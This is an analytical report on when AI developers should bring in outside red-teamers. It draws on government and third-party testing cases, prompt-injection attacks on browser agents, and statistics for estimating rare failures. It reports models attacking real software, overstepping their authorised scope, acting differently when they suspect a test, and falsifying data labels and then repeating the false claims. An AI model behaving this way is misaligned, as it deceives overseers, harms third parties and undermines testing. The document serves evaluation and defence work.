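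Astra looked much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test but more dangerous in AISI's. The two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI based its test on the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas AISI used recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. A model can learn to leave test equipment alone and still attack other people's software. AISI contributed a second idea of what might go wrong, which OpenAI would not have gained by repeating its own test.

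Both results are weaker evidence because Astra reasoned about the tests themselves. It often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that nothing was at stake, AISI's result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. OpenAI also found Astra reasoning about how its test worked, mostly about whether the task was meant to be impossible. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well to pass, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

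OpenAI released Astra on September 3, with AISI's early findings in the system card. For the release, OpenAI relied on filters that AISI had turned off for the test, and on a new system that monitors all tool use by outside customers. Later that month, it cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. Internal teams can clearly catch this sort of failure, but OpenAI has not said whether AISI's findings helped its staff know where to look.

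### What Apollo and Gray Swan added

Apollo Research, a non-profit that looks for deceptive behaviour, had only three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or held back a correction. It produced no false labels in another 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm bad data would cause.

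Apollo could only detect the fault in Astra because it ran the task so many times. At a rate of 17 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one falsification in 100 runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.0017)^100 ≈ 0.16.

A test as short as the one for GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed it about five times in six.

Apollo thought that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often showed awareness of being tested. This happened in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. OpenAI's account mentions no change to the model in response to Apollo's work. OpenAI mainly got a warning about how to interpret a good result, which is useful to have from a tester that doesn't need the model to be released.

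Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 indirect prompt injections selected from its 2026 public competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the corresponding risks over 15 attempts would be

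1 − 0.9623^15 ≈ 0.44 before, and 1 − 0.9979^15 ≈ 0.03 after.

The risk fell about fourteenfold on OpenAI's test and about threefold on Gray Swan's. The tests covered different tasks, and successful attacks probably cluster in a few weak spots, so the comparison is rough. But OpenAI also uses an automated attacker to train its models, and a model could easily improve more against the kind of attack it trained on than against attacks that people devise. An outside test set is a useful check for this, and it is cheaper than a new red-teaming exercise because the attacks already exist.

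### Flaws that outside testers missed too

Outside testers can miss flaws too. Before ChatGPT Agent's launch, several cybersecurity organisations and an internal red team tested it for prompt injection, and their findings informed its defences. CAISI was still able to hijack the released product. This is the closest documented case of a system failing after outside testing, although testers rather than criminals exposed the failure.

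OpenAI has not published what it asked those organisations to cover or what they concluded, so they may not have declared the product secure. CAISI's attack also relied on traditional software flaws, which a team looking for prompt injections might reasonably have left to others. But OpenAI still released a product with a serious weakness after paying attention to the right general risk and bringing in specialists.

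GPT-5 is a weaker example. Within five days of its release in August 2025, CyberScoop reported that security researchers had found many weaknesses that developers had already fixed in older models. One firm, SPLX, had tried more than 1,000 attack scenarios. The AI Agent Index lists four outside groups that had assessed the model, but they were assessing biology, hacking ability, autonomy and whether the model would hide its abilities, so they could all have done their work well without noticing any of the weaknesses SPLX was looking for.

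Flaws also remain after repeated testing by the same people. The government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's filters both before and after deployment. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

AISI had found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government release from December 2025. But the time its testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A developer that commissions the same team twice should measure progress by comparing the hours per finding, since the team will probably find something both times.

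### Would the developers' own staff have found them?

These cases are a biased sample. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of working with CAISI and AISI on the same day, and both presented the collaboration as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from the American standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed the work but referred readers to the companies for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did the same. An exercise that found nothing new gives a developer little to announce, and a developer has good reasons not to disclose a flaw it can't fix.

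Developers also choose which outside testers can examine a model before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing in September 2026. AISI can still test the model later, but by then people will already be using it with any flaws it has.

Published findings could understate the value of outside testing as well as overstate it. OpenAI withheld details of the attacks on ChatGPT Agent to avoid helping future attackers, and developers have the most reason to withhold the most serious findings. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

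Developers may also have missed these flaws only because their staff didn't spend long enough looking. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing, internal and external, on its biological safeguards, yet AISI still produced its dozen or more reports. That makes lack of time less likely to be the only reason. But some of those hours may have come after AISI's testing, and the total combines hours by staff and outsiders.

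The number of flaws found doesn't show how hard the next one will be to find, which is what a developer most wants to know. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* makes this objection to OpenAI's account of its red-teaming, because OpenAI fixed the flaws the testers found and the result no longer describes the system on sale. Unlike a single test followed by fixes, AISI's repeated rounds partly meet the objection, because its testers attacked the repaired safeguards and found the work harder.

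None of these cases compares outsiders with staff or a crowd under equal conditions, so the better results can't be credited to the testers' being outsiders. Expert red-teamers broke one of Anthropic's filter designs after bounty hunters had failed, but they had the help of automated tools. AISI and the 16 biosafety specialists both attacked ChatGPT Agent, but with different skills and access. OpenAI and AISI gave Astra different tests.

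A proper trial would freeze one system just before release and give it to three groups: employees who had not built its safeguards, a commissioned outside team, and invited bounty hunters. All three would get the same access, list of harms and number of hours. Graders who didn't know which group had sent each report would judge how serious the flaws were. The organisers would then repeat the trial with deeper access, and on several systems, because a single system might suit one group.

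The most useful result would be the overlap between the groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff find ten serious flaws and the outsiders find 12, of which four are the same. If the two groups search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

10 × 12 ÷ 4 = 30.

Suppose a developer's staff find 10 flaws and outside testers find 12, including four that the staff also found. That overlap suggests a total of about 30 flaws. The two groups have found 18 of them, so about 12 remain. If nine of the flaws were the same, the estimated total would be about 13, and the two groups would have found nearly all of them. The outsiders found 12 flaws in both cases, but they added eight to the staff's list in the first and only three in the second. In practice, some flaws are easier for everybody to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total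 too low.

The staff should then get as many extra hours as the outsiders had used. If the staff found seven of the outsiders' eight new flaws, the developer mainly needed more testing and could have hired more staff to do it. If they found only one, the outsiders had contributed something that more staff time would not replace. Setting the bounty's total prizes equal to the outside team's fee would also test what a developer gains by paying for effort, which the government cases can't show.

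## Which new capabilities call for outside testers?

When a developer adds a new capability area to a system, some earlier test results no longer apply because they describe the system before the change. The developer then has to decide whether its own staff can do the new testing.

### Why earlier results stop applying

Existing tests measure what the system could already do. A model that refuses harmful requests in chat may still carry them out once it has tools, such as a browser or access to files. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared how five language models handled matching harmful requests in chat and with tools, using 384 sets of requests per model. Depending on the model, 11% to 54% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe action when it had tools. At least four of the five models are small by the standards of 2026, and the leading commercial models may do better,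 but a developer can't know that from chat tests alone.

Ahmad and colleagues point out that developers also often lack reliable benchmarks (standard tests with a score) for a new kind of system, and don't yet have enough experience to know what a good one would measure. Testers who explore the system freely can help them find out. For example, testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, and OpenAI then built tests of whether one model could encode a message for another to decode.

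A developer's staff may not know enough to judge the results. OpenAI wanted scientists and security specialists to test GPT-4, but for the image generator DALL-E 3 it needed people who understood misleading pictures and bias. Ahmad and colleagues expect expertise to matter more as models improve, because a tester has to know more to recognise a dangerous answer in an advanced subject. Some of the relevant knowledge is classified, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that outside assessment is particularly helpful in those cases.

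New actions also change who can attack the system and who gets hurt. With a text-only assistant, the usual attacker is the user, who has to get an answer from the model and then act on it. If the assistant can read and send email, anyone who can email the user can attack it, and the user becomes the victim. A test in which the tester plays a malicious user does not cover this attack.

### The published triggers

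OpenAI has found external red-teaming particularly valuable in three situations, according to Ahmad and colleagues. The first is a marked gain in ability, such as the improved reasoning of its o1 models. The second is a new form of interaction, such as the feature that let DALL-E users replace part of a picture. The third is access to new tools or actions, such as running code.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* similarly suggests testing when a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, and when a developer makes a significant change to a released system, such as adding web search or letting customers retrain the model. Unlike OpenAI's list, it also includes outside developments, such as someone else releasing software that turns the model into a better agent or publishing a new way around its safeguards. These make the system more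 dangerous even though its developer has changed nothing, and a developer that reviews its testing only at launches would not notice.

The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment most valuable for models near or past a capability threshold, and for those that depend on a new kind of safeguard. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, such as the development of a biological weapon. For a model far below the threshold, outsiders may only need to check selected parts of the developer's own work.

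On this view, depending on the model, a large improvement may hardly matter and a small one can matter a great deal. This usefully corrects OpenAI's list, under which any marked gain is a reason to test. But thresholds only help with dangers the developer has defined in advance, and a product that leaks its customers' email may not come near any threshold.

Google DeepMind repeats its risk assessment if a new version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The company looks for such changes with tests that include automated benchmarks. These tests should detect gains in a familiar ability, but they could miss an ability that no benchmark measures. The paper scores the company at 10% for how often it runs evaluations, because it ties the frequency to a "safety buffer" that it doesn't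 explain.

These triggers are reasons to test again, but not all of them require outside testers. The AI Security Institute starts with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. If the results suggest a relevant gain, it spends another one to two weeks on manual testing, with some expert red-teaming. Only a large jump or a worrying finding leads to full expert red-teaming, which can take several weeks.

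The institute says it is an open question how well cheap tests can replace expensive ones, since the cheap tests may miss real dangers. The risk is greater for a new capability area, because automated tests written for the old system may not detect the new dangers. A developer that gives its system a new kind of action should therefore bring in human testers without waiting for an automated test to find a problem.

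### When old evidence still holds

A developer also needs to know when it can rely on tests of an earlier version. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers of the most capable models can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a usable rule for this. Signatories don't have to bring in outside evaluators if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they already have good reason to trust.

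The Code calls the trusted model a safe reference model. The developer must have completed a full risk assessment of it and found the risks acceptable. It must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think the risks unacceptable. The Code waives the full assessment for models already on the market when it came out in July 2025. A developer that adopts the rule for its own use should leave out this exception, because the comparison is worth little if nobody tested the reference model properly.

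The developer then checks three conditions separately for each kind of risk, so a new model could meet them for biological weapons but not for hacking.

The first condition is that the developer foresees no materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. The developer must go through a process of identifying risks before it decides, so it can't meet the condition by not thinking about them.

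Next, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk. Even so, an equally capable model will sometimes appear to fail by chance. Suppose a developer runs ten independent benchmarks, and each has a 5% chance of showing a rise outside the margin when nothing has really changed. The chance that at least one does so is

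1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

A false alarm of this kind costs the developer a closer look at one result, which is usually cheaper than missing a real gain.

Finally, there must be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. These include differences in design, abilities, tendencies, safeguards and "affordances" (what the model has the means to do, such as use a tool). The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

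The weak point is the word "known", because a developer that has looked less carefully will know of fewer differences. The developer also judges all three conditions itself. The Code partly deals with this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model.

The Code applies only to very capable models and to risks on the scale of a whole society or market, but the reasoning works for smaller developers too. The maker of a tutoring app could substitute the harms it most wants to prevent and compare each new version with the last one that somebody tested in full. It should not simply compare each version with the one before. If every update raises a relevant score by 2%, each rise may look negligible, but after ten updates the score has risen by

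1.02^10 − 1 ≈ 22%.

When a new version fails the comparison, some of the earlier work is still useful. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update calls into question only the evidence whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. A developer can often keep its task definitions, marking schemes and evidence about unchanged parts of the product. How much it should retest depends on the stakes, how hard it is to see what has changed, and how broad a claim it wants to make about the new version.

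### How much access to give

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for outside evaluators and suggests what each might suit. Each level includes all the access in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read answers and reasoning, including from versions that don't refuse; switch filters on and off | Standing instructions, available tools, outline of training topics, list of safeguards | Minor update, or a new model that poses low risk |
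| AL2 | Retrain the model on the testers' own data; see the probabilities behind its words and the filters' responses | How the tools are set up; detailed methods of internal tests | Significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter the model's internal calculations; full access to filters | Full internal test reports, design of the software that runs the agent, safety training data | Step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

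Testers get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. The EU Code treats that minimum as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got about a week. In a week, testers can use existing tools to find obvious flaws, but they can rarely design new tests. This is a serious limitation in a new capability area, where suitable tests may not exist yet.

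The levels are provisional, since Charnock and colleagues worked from public information about what evaluators receive. They found no case of outside evaluators inspecting the internals of a closed commercial model, so AL3 is largely untried. They think the leading companies could provide AL2 today.

### A text assistant gains a browser

Suppose a company has tested a text assistant thoroughly for harmful answers and now gives it a browser that can act in the user's logged-in accounts. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* illustrates the change with an assistant that could summarise a page about flights to London and can now book a flight.

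The new assistant can do a lot of damage with the user's permissions. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, asks users for permission to view their screens, send email, read their contacts and change their calendars, according to PPC Land. Other systems treat the browser's actions as legitimate user activity, according to a United Nations University analysis of Comet. If the user is an administrator at work, the browser may have administrator access too.

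The change clearly meets OpenAI's criterion of new tools and actions, and Ahmad and colleagues mention purchases and financial transactions as something to test. It also counts as a significant system change on the AI Security Institute's list. It is less clear whether the change meets the Frontier Model Forum's thresholds, because a browser may not make the assistant any more able to help with a weapon. But the company will probably need new safeguards against hijacking, and the Forum also recommends outside assessment for novel safeguards.

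The EU's three conditions are more decisive. The assistant fails the first because it creates a materially different way to cause harm. A stranger can now plant instructions on a web page that make the assistant send them the user's private email. It might still pass the benchmark condition, since the underlying model is the same and its scores on the old tests need not change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating the configuration a developer will actually deploy, because memory, tool-use rules and workflows can alter behaviour even when the model does not change. The assistant fails the third condition because browser access is a known difference that raises the risk. Failing one condition is enough, so the company can't rely on its old tests for this kind of harm.

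Earlier results from tests for insulting or biased text still apply when the assistant only writes. Tests of whether it refuses harmful requests need to be repeated with the browser switched on, and so do tests of dangerous knowledge, because an assistant that can search the web may find information that the model never learned.

The testers would need the finished product, test accounts filled with invented data, and an explanation of how web content reaches the model and which actions require the user's approval. They would not need to inspect the model's internal calculations. This combines AL1 access to the model with some of the information from AL2 and AL3. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to mix levels in this way.

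Before Perplexity launched Comet, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the testers showed that an attacker could extract private data from a user's Gmail account. In the same post, Perplexity's security lead says the work helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. A customer's endorsement on the seller's own blog is not neutral evidence, but the flaw was serious and Perplexity learned of it before launch.

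The commissioned test did not make Comet secure. Tom's Hardware reports that two other companies, Brave and Guardio, found further weaknesses after the launch. A month after Comet's debut, Brave demonstrated that a malicious command in a social media post could let an attacker take over a user's Perplexity account. Brave makes a competing browser, so it had a commercial reason to look for flaws. It isn't clear whether Trail of Bits missed this flaw, Perplexity had left it out of the test's scope, or the product changed after the test. In October 2025, Perplexity's security team wrote that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry", PPC Land reports. A company that adds such a browser should budget for more than one round of outside testing.

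### A faster version and a bought-in model

Now suppose the company makes the original text assistant respond in 10% less time and changes nothing else. The assistant has no new tools or forms of interaction and is not markedly more capable, and it is hard to think of a new way it could cause harm. Somebody running automated attacks could make about 11% more attempts per hour (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11), which is unlikely to matter much. The EU Code lists speed among the possible sources of risk, though, so a hacking agent that became ten times faster might call for outside testers.

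The company should still check that only the speed has changed, because some methods of making a model faster also alter its answers slightly. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), which deals with medical AI, warns that even minor updates can bring back old biases or make a system less reliable for some groups of patients. It recommends repeating the original measurements without rebuilding the whole evaluation. The company's own staff can do this, and they need outside help only if the results differ.

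A company that buys a model from a supplier cannot rely on the supplier's tests alone. Suppose a bank adds a supplier's model to its app so that customers can ask about their accounts and make payments. The model is not new, and the supplier may have tested it well, but not with the bank's data, instructions and payment system, which create most of the new risk.

The bank can't easily use the "similarly safe or safer" rule, because it doesn't know enough about the reference model, the one it would compare its own with. The Code assumes a developer has adequate knowledge only if the developer built the reference model itself or has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most customers of a commercial supplier have far less information than this.

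A bank that uses a supplier's model in its app can at least ask what evidence the supplier has. *Silent Updates* (2026) includes several questions that a buyer could ask. Which exact version did the supplier evaluate? Can a customer match the version on sale to a published safety evaluation? Does the supplier repeat and republish the evaluation when it updates the model? If the supplier can't answer, the bank doesn't know whether the published results describe the model in its app. If the supplier later changes the model, the bank may have to test again even though it has not changed its own product.

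A bank that builds an agent on another company's model would waste money by paying someone to retest the model's knowledge of biology. It should have somebody attack the parts it added, such as access to accounts and limits on payments. Outsiders could help with this, because the bank may have good security staff but nobody who has attacked an AI agent. It can usually give them only ordinary access to the model, because it has no more than that itself.

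### The case for waiting

A developer that clearly needs outside testers may still do better to test internally first. Its own staff understand the design and see the first results, so they can find the easy flaws and tell outsiders where to concentrate. Ahmad and colleagues recommend using internal teams early for this reason. They also warn that external red-teaming takes a lot of time and money, which smaller organisations may not have. A developer that spends its testing budget on a prototype may have nothing left to test the product it releases.

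A model partway through training can also be harder to use and less capable than the finished one, so testers may underestimate the danger and may report flaws that later disappear. The Frontier Model Forum therefore considers open-ended outside assessments most valuable when the model is representative of what the public will use. Even a late test can go out of date, because a model may change significantly during the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

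Waiting until the last moment is risky too. If testers discover that an assistant should never send email without the user's approval, the developer may have to redesign the product, and it is much less likely to do so a few days before launch. Internal testing can also become an excuse for delay if staff keep finding minor flaws and nobody sets a date for the outside test.

A reasonable compromise is to hire outside experts for a few days while the design is still easy to change. They can work out who might attack the new capability, what an attacker would want and which actions would be hardest to undo. The developer's staff then test and repair the product, and when the product is nearly finished, the outside team returns for the main test. If that test takes four weeks and the repairs take another two, the developer needs a nearly final version six weeks before release. If the developer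 can't wait that long, it could first release a browser that reads public pages without logging in, and add access to the user's accounts after the testers have finished.

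## How does the number of users change the decision?

Giving a system to more people can increase the harm it does, even if the system itself doesn't change. This effect is easiest to calculate for accidental failures.

### Accidental failures

If each conversation fails with probability p, then N conversations produce pN failures on average. If they fail independently of one another, the chance of at least one failure is

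1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose p, the chance that a conversation produces a failure, is one in a million. In 100,000 conversations, the developer should expect 0.1 failures and has about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one. In a billion conversations, it should expect 1,000 failures. A pilot with 1,000 users who each have ten conversations a day takes ten days to reach 100,000 conversations. A popular assistant can reach a billion quickly, since people now query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

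Before release, the developer doesn't know p and has to infer it from tests. If n tests produce no failures, the highest rate that still has a 5% chance of giving such a clean result satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a developer runs n tests and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about one failure in a thousand. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and a failure rate at that bound would still produce about 1,000 failures in a billion conversations. To lower the bound on expected failures to one, the developer would need about three times as many clean tests as there will be conversations.

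Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence of harm, advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. AI developers should likewise ask how reliably their graders catch failures. If an automated grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/n.

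### Replaying real conversations

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests before release provide little evidence of how often a model will misbehave afterwards. Its method, which OpenAI now uses, takes real conversations with an older model, removes that model's last reply and has the new model write another. An automated grader then counts the failures.

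Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and compared the forecasts with the rates after release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven using OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But they expected one form of cheating to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and it occurred 35.2 times. Overall, their GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming no change from the previous model.

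OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for forecasting how often a model will behave in certain ways after release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A billion messages could therefore contain almost 5,000 failures of a kind it would miss. OpenAI says developers still need red-teaming for failures this rare.

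This forecasting is mostly work for a developer's own staff, because they have access to users' conversations. Outsiders can use public conversations instead. When OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset, its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside team could therefore roughly check a developer's forecasts without seeing its customers' messages.

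### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models. A model may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth, so they measured each request's elicitation probability, the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. This distinguishes requests that nearly worked from those that were never likely to work.

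They then took the ten requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. For each probability q, they plotted −log(−log q) against the logarithm of the number of requests a tester would need to find one with a probability at least that high. Under fairly general assumptions, these points should lie close to a straight line, which they extended to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. If q is the worst request's success rate, −ln q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, it reaches 3.9 at 100,000. The worst request would then succeed about 2% of the time, even though no request in the test set had a success rate close to that.

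To study misuse, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on all the requests.

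Most of these experiments measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which takes less work than generating and grading full answers. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the researchers predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and they were right in 75% of cases. They never forecast beyond about a thousand times the size of the test set, and they assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones.

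Angell and colleagues later measured rare failures with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly questioning the model takes. They sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then correct for its higher failure rate. They also found that trying each request only once can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests when each was tried once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Their method requires the model's parameters, so a tester with ordinary public access can't use it.

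In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare bad results using only prompts and answers. They repeatedly select the prompts with the worst results and search near them. If each round keeps the worst tenth, six rounds reach results as rare as one in a million (0.1^6). So far they have tested this on answers that run too long or repeat themselves, and they warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often users would see such answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample more from partly written answers that seem likely to end badly.

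### Directed search and monitoring

Failures tend to cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes variations on school mathematics problems in which a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the errors. A developer that suspects which inputs cause failures can learn much more by testing those than by adding ordinary prompts.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a user in a mental health crisis. Three million ordinary tests would include about 300 such conversations. If the model handled all 300 well, the upper bound on its failure rate in a crisis would be 3/300, or 1%. The developer could get the same bound by testing only 300 realistic crisis conversations, and could spend some of the savings on a psychologist to write and grade them.

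A directed search doesn't show how often a failure will happen in ordinary use, and nobody can search in places they haven't thought of. The developer therefore also needs monitoring, which becomes more informative as a product grows. If a failure occurs 1,000 times in a billion conversations, a monitor that catches only 1% of cases should still flag about ten. But if it also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, staff will have to find those ten among 100,000 false alarms. Monitoring also comes too late for a failure that does irreparable harm the first time it happens.

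### Why attackers are different

These calculations treat each conversation as a random draw from ordinary use, but an attacker keeps trying until something works and may then tell others. Jones and colleagues explicitly leave out attackers who adapt to the model.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. With the best model and new safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

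1 − (1 − 0.014)^100 ≈ 0.76.

Successes probably cluster in the weakest environments, so the true figure is likely lower. But a persistent attacker's chances are still much better than 1.4%.

The average is even less useful when attackers share jailbreaks. Bounty hunters took an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak of Anthropic's older filters, but someone can copy a jailbreak from a forum in minutes. Suppose each attacker has a one in 2,000 chance of finding a jailbreak in a month. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds is about 5% with 100 attackers and more than 99% with 10,000. If the finder posts the jailbreak and one conversation in 10,000 comes from someone who wants to use it, a billion conversations could include 100,000 successful attacks, which the developer could not have predicted from the estimate of 1,000 accidental failures.

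### A small release can be more dangerous

Growth can bring more attackers, put more people at risk and make a product harder to withdraw. These don't always increase together.

The number of attackers depends partly on what they can gain. A browser agent with a million users is a better target than one with 1,000, because the same malicious web page can hijack many more people's accounts. But a biology model may attract determined attackers even if only a few laboratories have access to it.

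The number of possible victims may have little to do with the number of users. Someone who misuses a biology model could hurt people who have never heard of it. Suppose 200 laboratory staff have access, one person in 1,000 would try to cause an epidemic, and one attempt in 100 would succeed. The chance of an epidemic is then about

200 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.002,

or one in 500. By comparison, an app that suggests names for boats might have 50 million users and give one in 1,000 of them an offensive name. A one in 500 chance of an epidemic is much worse than 50,000 rude boat names. The biology model needs outside specialists before its small release, while the boat app can probably manage with a word filter and a button for complaints.

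Whether a developer can safely withdraw a system depends on how people use it. The developer of a hosted chatbot can change it for everyone at once. But if hospitals or banks have built their own services on it, switching it off may also cause harm, so the developer has more reason to test it before they rely on it.

### Starting with fewer users

A staged release limits the number of people a flaw can hurt while the developer looks for it. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the first stage of one such release, in August 2025, for an agent that could click, type and browse for its users. Anthropic chose testers whose work was not safety-critical, blocked the agent from financial sites and had it ask permission before high-risk actions.

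| Stage | Who could use it | Attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan | 23.6% before new safeguards, 11.2% after |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 and new safeguards |
| By late August 2026 | All paid subscribers | None with three recent models, 0.3% with a fourth |

All these figures are Anthropic's own. The first comes from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in which the agent acted without asking for permission. Willison called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic used different tests at each stage, so the table doesn't show a steady improvement on one scale.

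Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the latest test, which used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. The attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, even with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. This is about 12 times the rate Anthropic reported when it opened the agent to all Max subscribers. Differences in grading and model settings may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from the better attacks. Anthropic doesn't say who employed the red-teamers.

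Staged release is therefore only a partial substitute for hiring red-teamers. The pilot could show Anthropic how people really browse, which the company said internal tests could not reproduce. But pilot users are mostly trying to get their work done, and criminals have little reason to build an attack for 1,000 people. Even if nobody in a pilot of that size is hijacked, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the hijacking rate at about three in 1,000 users over the same period. At that rate, 3,000 out of a million users would be hijacked, before counting the effect of any extra attackers that the larger audience attracts.

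A pilot also does little to prevent a harm that one user can cause alone. The developer of the biology model would need to test it before giving anyone access, and then give access only to people it has reason to trust.

### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer that publishes a model's parameters, or weights, can no longer release it in stages. Anyone can copy and change the model, and the developer can't recall it, monitor its use or make people install a repaired version. The developer also can't count the users, so it would have to guess N in the formulas above.

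Trained refusals offer less protection in this case. Angell and colleagues made less safe versions of five open models without retraining them. Outside testers should therefore spend less time looking for jailbreaks and more time measuring how dangerous the model becomes once someone removes its safeguards.

The developer could first offer the model as a hosted service and publish the weights a few months later. It would learn about accidental failures while it could still fix them, but not what people could do with a modified copy. If the model might give serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack, the developer therefore has a strong reason to pay independent red-teamers to test modified copies before it publishes the weights. The developer of a small open model that only corrects spelling can reasonably skip this test.

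### Is there a threshold?

No published source seems to set a number of users above which a developer should commission a red team. The Frontier Model Forum says the timing and depth of outside assessment depend on the model, how people will use it, the assessors' qualifications and the risk.

Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission considers this when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The Annex lists registered end users as a separate criterion, with no number attached. The 10,000 figure is a marker of reach, so a developer can't infer from it that a model with fewer business users would be safe without a red team.

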